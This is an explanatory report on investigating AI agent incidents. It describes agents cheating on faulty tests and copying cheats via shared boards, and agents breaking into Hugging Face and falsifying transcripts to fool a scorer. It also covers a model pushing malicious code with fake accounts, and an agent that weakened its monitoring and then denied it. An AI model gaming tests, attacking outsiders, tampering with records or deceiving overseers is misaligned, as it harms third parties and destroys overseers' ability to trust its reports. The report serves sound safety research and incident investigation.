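The agents that attacked Hugging Face could read one another's messages, so each could influence what the others did. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

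When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and so agents had no one to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. These two groups differed in both their instructions and whether they worked in teams, but the agents in teams cheated less, so being in a team cannot explain the increase. An investigator who compared only teams with lone agents would have wrongly attributed the increase to teamwork.

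Copying began once there was something to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The size of the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 52 points |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 77 points |
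| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 41 points |

All three are OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Any estimate of how much the message board contributed to the July breach therefore has to be for a particular model, because the same messages might have had little effect on another one.

Vaid also tested remedies. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents went on to cheat if the record did not yet show the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did. A company that relies on agents to warn one another would need the warning to arrive before the cheat is accepted.

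In larger networks, where each of 256 agents could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap may come from the problem the agents were working on, since a problem that makes cheating more likely does so for both an agent and its neighbours. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid's controlled comparison is more reliable. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings.

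Vaid's experiments tested cheating on programming problems, which is very different from breaking into a company, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Nobody has published a replay of the ExploitGym agents with and without their message board. Such a replay would be expensive because agents on a shared board influence one another, so a rerun with 1,200 of them gives only one observation of whether an attack starts. An investigator would have to repeat the whole run many times to estimate a rate.

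### Replaying an incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Another incident in July 2026 was easier to replay because the agents worked separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that block hacking. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

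The counts from this incident happen to resemble those in the invented table. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. AISI found ten such runs in all. The tenth was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Sol had 35 runs, so its rate was about 3%. Using Sol instead of Mythos 5 would have removed about 18 of the 21 percentage points, though a rate based on one such run is very uncertain. Cutting off internet access would have removed nearly all 21, unless an agent had broken out as OpenAI's did.

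AISI said its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, The Record reported. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both statements can be true, and each organization was describing the cause it could do something about.

Mythos 5 attacked a stranger. It had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggests it took them for characters in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

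An agent on a long job cannot process its whole record at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue from there, with an AI simulator that had no internet access responding to its commands. They ran 25 replays with no additions, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

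Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications added, so the clarifications had no measurable effect on its actions. However, about four were enough to change its answers when the researchers asked about the attack. It then usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 replays, so the explicit order lowered the attack rate by 88 percentage points.

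This counts heavily against the explanation that readers would most naturally take from the agent's reasoning. Anthropic had at first accepted a similar explanation in July, when it disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during its own tests and said the models had believed the targets were simulated. After replaying those incidents, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said.

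Anthropic's replays also show that a remedy may work for one model but not another. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it assumed was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

In another case, an internal research model stopped attacking once it realized that its target was real. An investigator who saw only that run might have credited the model with restraint. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it kept attacking in most runs, so the good outcome may have been luck. Luck may also explain why the OpenAI agent called the attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Only replays could show whether its situation differed from the other agents' or it was an ordinary agent on an unusual run.

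### How far to trust a replay

In every replay, Järviniemi and colleagues had to depart from the original incident by replacing words such as "persona" and "sim" in the real summary with neutral ones. Even in the replays without additions, the agent therefore started with a more accurate picture than the original agent had. The replays also began after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, so they measure what would have stopped an attack already under way. Something milder than "DO NOT ATTACK" might have prevented the model from choosing that plan.

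The number of replays limits the precision of the estimated rates. Three attacks in 25 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. That is enough to show that the order helped, but not how safe the model is with it. Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. An investigator would need over 2,000 runs of each condition to tell a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%, as in the invented table.

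The hardest problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also recorded the main reason each model gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
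| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that never tried are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about obstacles, so it might attack if the target were easier.

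Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore come from better conduct, better detection of tests, or both. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

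A model's suspicion that its environment is fake can also raise its measured attack rate. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Because of this, it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet, and its 32% rate may be too high.

When Anthropic built its own version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. AISI's figures for the same three models were 60%, 1% and 0.3%. In both sets of results, replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model lowered the rate by at least 50 percentage points. But the remaining rate was about 30% in Anthropic's results and 1% or less in AISI's, and a deployer needs to know that rate when deciding whether to give the new model access to anything important.

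### Decisions that nobody can rerun

Investigators can't replay the decisions of OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27, or of the leaders who approved the restart on July 7, because those people now know what happened next.

Some questions about OpenAI's decisions can be answered without an experiment. If OpenAI had kept the test switched off after the outage, the attack of July 8 to 13 would not have happened, because the agents would not have been running. The effect of stopping the test on June 27 is much harder to judge. Stopping then would have ended that run, but OpenAI did stop the test a week later, missed the significance of the message board, and started again. Whether an earlier stop would have helped depends on what the staff would have learned from it.

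Training decisions are in between. A developer could retrain a model with one thing changed, but this would be very expensive. Retraining is the only direct way to find out whether OpenAI's research model learned to use message boards because it trained while one was open. Smaller experiments are already possible. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

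To assess a management decision, investigators could give the June 27 alert to on-call engineers at other companies, with only the information available that day, and count how many would stop the test. This would show how unusual the decision was, but not what stopping would have achieved. Investigators could also compare many incidents to see whether companies that stop by default suffer less harm, but few companies publish the records this would require. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that companies should preserve the organizational context of an incident, including who could approve or escalate a decision, as well as the technical logs.

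Until they do, investigators will have precise figures for only some causes, and they may be tempted to treat those as the important ones. OpenAI can report a hundredfold effect for a prompt and scaffolding, but has no such number for the decision to restart. The furniture company could measure the effect of a clearer database name to within a percentage point. It could not rerun the six weeks when nobody read the backup warnings, although a working backup would have cut the four-day shutdown to an hour.

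## What an investigator can see and believe

Replays can only test causes that an investigator has thought of, and those ideas come from the evidence an accident leaves behind. With an AI agent, the four main sources of evidence are the log of its actions, the chain of thought it wrote while working, its answers to questions asked afterwards, and the model itself.

The outside investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach shows the limits of such evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026, worked through about 1,300 agent transcripts, and talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Few outsiders have had as much access to a developer's records, but the investigators still could not settle several important questions.

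### Logs of what the agent did

A log can show what an agent did and in what order. The furniture company's log would show that its agent listed two databases and deleted the live one, but not whether the agent misread the name or guessed. A log is useful only if it is complete and accurate, and the investigators had trouble with both.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

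OpenAI then ran a simple search for the board's address and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author.

The larger set also changed the findings, because investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records. Normally, a service on the agent's virtual computer receives each command, runs it and returns the result, and the transcript records the command and the result. Some agents broke into the part of the computer where this service ran. On July 9 they could add false text to a result. By July 11 they could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

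At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain alterations of this kind. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators knew about. Every alteration they found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts, so the main account of the attack is probably sound. But the investigators could not rule out subtler changes.

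OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But transcripts that OpenAI supplied contain altered results, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. They could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts, but OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy.

A second log that the agent cannot reach protects well against a false one. The message board was on a different server from the transcripts, so comparing the two helped check both. However, OpenAI copied the board's contents on July 20, and agents had gained administrator access to the board's server by July 19. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used its own records to identify roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

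The furniture company could get much of this protection cheaply by sending the database's own record of deletions to a machine the agent has no login for.

### What the agent wrote before it acted

A chain of thought can show what an agent noticed and planned. If an agent writes that its user has authorized only one target, an investigator can be fairly sure that it knew about the limit when it attacked another. The investigator can be much less sure that the agent's written reasons caused the attack. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to this written reasoning, but they warn that it does not always match the reasoning that leads to a model's actions.

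In the replays of Mythos 5, correcting its apparent belief that its targets were fictional did not stop the attack. Investigators should treat an agent's written reason as a hypothesis and, where they can, test it by changing the fact it depends on.

The agents in the July breach were unusually candid in their chains of thought. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found none that planned to falsify its chain of thought to fool the scorer. They suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. A model that has never been rewarded or penalized for what it writes there has less reason to disguise it. This fits the 2025 finding that penalizing models for their reasoning can lead them to hide it.

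Investigators may not be able to count on such candour for long. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the written reasoning of AI models is becoming less informative, because the models solve more hard problems without it and can better control what it shows.

The public has even less evidence. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the parts they were unsure about. Readers cannot check whether a paraphrase makes a vague remark sound like a clear intention.

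### Questioning the agent and rerunning the model

When an agent explains an event afterward, the model writes new text from whatever record it has at that point, and that record may have gaps. One agent in the July breach lost part of its recent history when its sandbox was reset, then found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. If asked why it had sent them, it could only have guessed.

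An agent may also give a false account of what it did. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its safety monitoring and then denied doing so.

Questioning an agent can still help if its answer leads to something people can check. Suppose the furniture company's agent says it chose the live database because nobody had used it for a year. The company can look in the log for a command that checked when anyone last used the database. If there is none, the agent had no basis for its answer, and the company should look for another explanation.

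Investigators can best test explanations of an incident by replaying it with the model involved. They could not do this with the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. It also preserves the evidence, since OpenAI could later let investigators run the model in a secure setting.

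Investigators need a model's training records to learn how it came to behave as it did, because rerunning the finished model would not show this. The finding that cheating and probing became more common during training comes from OpenAI's own review of millions of training and evaluation runs. It is plausible and does not make OpenAI look good. But the chart of the probing covers only "some part of training" for one run, and checking it was outside the investigators' remit.

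### AI analysts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the three investigators could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but acknowledge that they often had to rely on the agents' judgement.

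The analysts made mistakes that took some time to find. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts could also be too sympathetic to the agents they were studying. One analyst's summary did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it labelled a malicious code change as a network diagnostic. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. One of its reasons was that other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

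Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the investigators' use of Sol, a model involved in the incident. Some asked whether OpenAI had allowed the investigators to use another company's model, a question the report does not answer. A different model could make similar mistakes, but it would be less likely to share all of Sol's. Investigators could have two developers' models classify the same transcripts, then read those the models classify differently. They would also need to read some on which the models agree, in case both are wrong.

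### Did the agents want the answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and his co-authors think the more important motive was to learn how the test was scored.

Part of the evidence comes from the AI analysts, who classified 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They labeled about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% as mainly trying to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These labels are rough, and the two groups overlap. An agent that read another's attempt might have been trying to copy the solution or to learn how the scorer had judged it.

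The agents' actions support the same conclusion without relying on their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues report that agents could already generate the answers more than a day before one agent found the Hugging Face logins. An agent that only needed an answer could have submitted it and stopped.

Some agents also set traps that would send information about the scorer to the board after those agents had submitted their own work. One trap revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Such traps would have been of little use to agents looking for solutions.

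Some evidence supports OpenAI's version. Agents downloaded private files, which could have contained solutions, from CyberGym, a similar hacking test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. "Solution" can mean a working attack on the target as well as the answer the scorer expects. But many agents already believed that their task had no working attack. Most likely, the agents had mixed motives and most cared more about the scorer.

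The right prevention depends on what the agents wanted. If they wanted solutions, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by keeping solutions off any site they might reach. If they wanted to learn about the scorer, that would have achieved little, but accurately describing the scoring might have removed their main reason to attack. They would probably have cheated anyway, by submitting the answers they had generated.

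Which explanation is correct also affects how far investigators should trust the records. An agent that expects a scorer to read its transcript has a reason to alter it, and investigators depend on the same transcript. An agent that steals an answer may have no such reason. OpenAI could test the two explanations by running the research model with an accurate description of the scorer, or with the solutions supplied, and comparing how often agents attack outside systems.

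### What OpenAI left outside the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, main actions, reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

The investigators excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how to correct it, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. They also did not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

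Under these limits, the investigators could identify impossible tasks and the message board as causes, because both fell within the seven questions, but they could not make a finding about the missing monitors or the decision to restart the test, however important those were. Someone who read only their report might therefore overestimate the role of the agents and the test. This is the kind of distraction from managers' decisions that Nguyen and her co-authors feared.

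OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but almost all the data came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The investigators saw one earlier transcript, from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access to the package server on June 26. That agent found a message board already in use and seems to have discussed instructions from another agent. The investigators had evidence that agents were coordinating before July 7, but lacked the records to trace how the coordination began.

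One commenter on LessWrong argued that the investigators should have asked to include the earlier events and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Another objected that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and decide whether to invite the same people back, so the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The second commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, if necessary by law.

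Wijk and colleagues disclosed that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free computing, and they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions. OpenAI also invited them back twice and supplied the data that filled the gaps in their first drafts.

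The investigators' report contradicts OpenAI's on the agents' motive and, apparently, on the altered records, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not dictate the findings. If the investigators had withdrawn, the public might never have learned about either disagreement. But there were questions they could not ask, so their report is weak evidence of which decisions at OpenAI mattered most, even though it is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote over about a week.

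### Which records to keep

Most companies that use agents will never invite outside investigators, but they may still need to explain an accident months later. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of record:

- Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including instructions, written reasoning and the times of actions.
- System documentation includes the exact version of the model, its settings, and a history of changes to its training and software.
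- Tool information covers what each tool let the agent do, how the agent got access, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after the agent used it.

Some of this information is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include basic facts and redacted logs, and that developers and deployers keep the rest and provide it to investigators on request. For serious incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the same model and software that were involved. Without that access, nobody outside the developer can faithfully replay the incident.

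Records take up storage and can expose users' private data, so companies delete many of them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it found a violation of its rules. They recommend a similar default, with longer periods for riskier work or when someone needs to investigate.

Keeping logs for thirty days would not always be enough. The furniture company's backup had been broken for six weeks when the live database disappeared. If another agent had switched off the backup by mistake, the log of that action would already be gone. A company should keep an agent's logs for at least as long as the agent's mistakes could go unnoticed.

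For the July breach, OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and his co-authors had to estimate when each action took place. In their tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could make an agent appear to have followed an order that was given after it acted.

Companies should also record what their staff notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. A dated note of whom the team told would help explain why the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it.

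METR proposed fuller investigations shortly before its work at OpenAI began. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, the researchers would be able to use the models and training data and interview staff. Ideally, developers would also retrain models without certain data to see what changed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation first.

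At OpenAI, METR's staff got the transcripts and interviews but not the main model or its training data. They had no legal right to either.

### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union and California require some AI companies to report serious incidents, but they differ on whether a company must also explain the causes. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Deadline for a first report | Must the company analyse the cause? |
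|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | It must investigate |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | The Act's duties are in force; the code is voluntary | 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, if it signed the code |
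| California's SB 53, for frontier models | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |

Article 73 helps preserve evidence. A company investigating an incident may not, before telling the authorities, alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. But the article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some hiring systems, so it would probably not cover an agent that tidies up a furniture company's databases.

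The code comes closest to requiring a root-cause analysis of an agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which asked companies for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The final version, published in July 2025, kept both. It also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models. The attack on Hugging Face could be such a breach, although it is less clear that the code covers a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

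The Act defines a serious incident as one that has already caused harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition excludes near misses. The furniture company's agent would have made the same mistake if the backup had worked, and investigators could have learned almost as much from it.

California's SB 53 covers some events before they cause harm. A company must report a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. SB 53 requires only a short description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies.

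Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the July breach, so this deception clause is the one most likely to apply. OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. But they did so to fool an automated scorer, and a company could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. Whether the company had to report such a breach could then depend on what its agents were trying to achieve, and the company would hold most of the evidence of that.

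## Whether just culture extends to AI agents

Laws can make a company report an incident, but the company often depends on its own staff to find out what happened. In a just culture, the company encourages staff to talk by promising not to punish honest mistakes. When an AI agent makes the mistake, it is less clear whom that promise should protect.

### Four purposes of just culture

Organizations adopt just culture to hear about errors, to treat people fairly, to learn from accidents and to deter recklessness.

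The furniture company needs its engineer's cooperation to learn what happened, whereas it can learn much of what an agent did from a log. But training can teach a model to conceal things, so how a developer treats disclosure still matters.

Fairness mainly concerns people. The engineer would lose a job and a reputation if dismissed for a slip that any colleague could have made, but switching off an agent wrongs nobody unless AI models can be harmed, which remains unproven. The people around the agent may need more protection than before, because a company that can't punish the agent may punish one of them instead.

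Just culture also helps an organization keep people who have learned from their mistakes. But if an agent has no memory of its mistake, the company loses nothing by replacing it, as long as investigators can still rerun the same model.

Punishing recklessness is meant to deter others, and researchers can test whether a threat deters an agent. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks. In each task, one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. The researchers instructed the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They also told some agents that a human auditor would review every change, and some that they faced a shutdown.

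The threat of a shutdown made almost no difference to the three models that cheated in the main experiment, which did so in 67% of runs with the threat and 68% with no pressure. The notice about an auditor cut cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43% and by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75%, but had no clear effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus. The single-model figures come from analyses Ozer and Nti added later, and the effect in their planned test was not statistically significant.

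When DeepSeek cheated, the notice made it more likely to consider the risk of detection, which it did in 53% of those runs, up from 18% without the notice. One Qwen agent edited the forbidden test file and reasoned that an auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary". A company that wants to rely on deterrence would have to test whether it works on the model it uses.

### The debate in aviation

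In 2023, *HindSight*, a safety magazine from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, published two articles on AI and just culture that reached different conclusions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, the law professor Franchina (2023) points out that people used to know a machine's inputs, how it worked and what it should produce, so questions about mistakes and negligence concerned only humans. AI systems can make mistakes of their own, and Franchina thinks it would be unfair to place all the responsibility on the humans who oversee them. But he thinks the principle "should not be amended" and that organizations should apply it with AI as another participant.

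Baumgartner and Malakis would consider redefining just culture, which depends on the idea of an honest mistake. They ask whether the line between honest mistakes and negligence should move when nobody can explain why a system made a suggestion. They also note that AI systems can change their behaviour as they receive new data, which older automation generally does not. A controller's experience with such a system could therefore go out of date. They consider the organization responsible for the unexplained "black box", and their concern covers engineers and testers as well as controllers.

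The articles disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both are mainly about protecting people and neither proposes leniency for software. Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, notes that "gross negligence" and "wilful violations" in the legal definition of just culture imply intent and an understanding of right and wrong, and asks whether such human terms could ever apply to AI.

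Franchina has the better argument about the wording, because a rule that judges conduct against experience and training can already protect a controller who was never taught about an AI assistant's weaknesses. But Baumgartner and Malakis are right that organizations need to do more than add AI to the list of players. Until an organization decides what its staff should know about the system, nobody can judge whether a mistake is consistent with their training.

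### Running the substitution test on an agent

The furniture company could apply the substitution test to its engineer only by asking colleagues what they would have done, but it can apply the test to an agent by giving substitutes the actual task.

Asking AI agents what they would do is not enough. Ozer and Nti gave models programming tasks and written dilemmas about work, each dilemma with an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the honest option in all 200 of its dilemmas but cheated in 86% of its programming runs. Kimi K3 also chose the honest option every time but cheated in 69% of its programming runs.

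The result means something different for each kind of substitute:

| Who repeats the task | If most do the same | If few do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same agent | The model does this regularly, so change the model or the situation | The run was unusual, so add barriers that can absorb a rare error |
| Agents built on other models | The task invites the error, or developers train their models in similar ways | The model may be a poor choice for this job |
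| Engineers who used to do the job | The task misleads people too, so fix the task | The engineers may know something that nobody told the agent |

In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs. Four of the other six models also cheated in most of theirs, so Gemini would pass the substitution test by the usual standard. But two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238 of them, so current models were clearly able to do the task honestly.

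When most people make the same slip, investigators can reasonably treat it as a limit of human attention and redesign the task. But developers can change their models, and a fault that many models share may only mean that several developers reward the same things. Showing that other models would have made the same error therefore doesn't excuse an agent's developer.

An agent that fails the substitution test does not deserve blame in the way a reckless engineer might. The failure is a reason to ask who chose that model and what they knew about it. Investigators can apply the same test to those people by asking whether a comparable company with the same information would have let this agent delete live data.

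### Penalties that teach concealment

Fear of punishment can silence people without making them more careful, and training can have a similar effect on a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that if a developer penalizes a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the model can learn to hide its thinking and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore put no direct pressure on the chain of thought of either model.

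The penalty has this effect because it applies to what the model writes, while the reward still comes from finishing the task. A model that cheats silently scores better than one that cheats and says so, so training makes silent cheating more common, even if the model feels no fear.

The same risk applies to what an agent tells its user. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of the 83 runs in which it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained it when it cheated. A developer who penalized cheating only when the agent's own report revealed it would discourage disclosures like Kimi's and leave Gemini's cheating unpenalized.

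Developers still have to discourage cheating, much as organizations that practise just culture do not tolerate sabotage. Developers can penalize cheating without penalizing an agent for admitting it, for example by checking the agent's program against hidden tests. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) suggests that developers can also train models to keep their reasoning readable, without using feedback from a particular monitor.

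### A way to say that a task cannot be done

An agent with an impossible task needs a permitted way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested the effect of providing one. The instructions already told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but the software kept returning failed work for another attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 54% of one set of tasks and its o3 model in 49%.

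The researchers then let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run at once. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Telling an agent to stop may achieve little if the software around it doesn't let it stop.

Ozer and Nti changed only the instructions, telling agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was "an acceptable outcome". None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs, whereas the five that had cheated before the change did so in 88% of comparable runs. The added instructions contained both an order and a reassurance, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

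Agents that can flag a task instead of completing it might give up on tasks that are merely hard. Zhong and colleagues found that flagging reduced performance on solvable tasks relatively little, and a developer could limit the problem by rewarding only flags that turn out to be correct. A deployer also needs someone to read the flags. At the furniture company, a flag sent to the mailbox that received the backup warnings would have gone unread.

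There is some evidence that cheating by agents resembles cheating by people who are afraid to admit failure. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that representations of emotions inside a model affect its behaviour, and that teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation could make them take fewer poor shortcuts in code. When Ozer and Nti told agents that they had failed repeatedly and been criticized for it, cheating rose from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated in the main experiment.

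But the threat of a shutdown, which would presumably frighten a person more than criticism, had no such effect. The models may have recognized the threat as part of a test. Both studies' results could hold even if models feel nothing. Seeing a manager treat a colleague fairly may reassure a frightened employee, but an agent that starts each task afresh has no memory of such events, so its candour depends on its instructions and on what its developer rewarded in training.

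### Following or overriding an AI's advice

Suppose an AI assistant advises an air traffic controller to hold an aircraft on the ground. The controller clears it for take-off anyway, and the aircraft nearly hits another. The record of the assistant's correct advice makes the controller look reckless. If the controller follows a wrong suggestion instead, people ask why a trained professional obeyed a machine.

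Kirwan calls this a double bind, because the human is easy to blame either way. Franchina asks whether controllers have a duty to follow the assistant, and whether its suggestion can be used as evidence against them. He wants organizations to settle in advance who decides, when, and by what standard.

Outcomes are a particularly bad guide to whether a controller should have overridden an AI assistant. Suppose there are only two options, the controller picks the wrong one 10% of the time, the assistant does so 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 34% of cases, with the controller right in 27% and the assistant right in 7%. The controller should therefore override the assistant whenever they disagree, but will still be wrong in about one disagreement in five. An investigator who looks only at accidents will see those cases and may conclude that the controller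 was arrogant.

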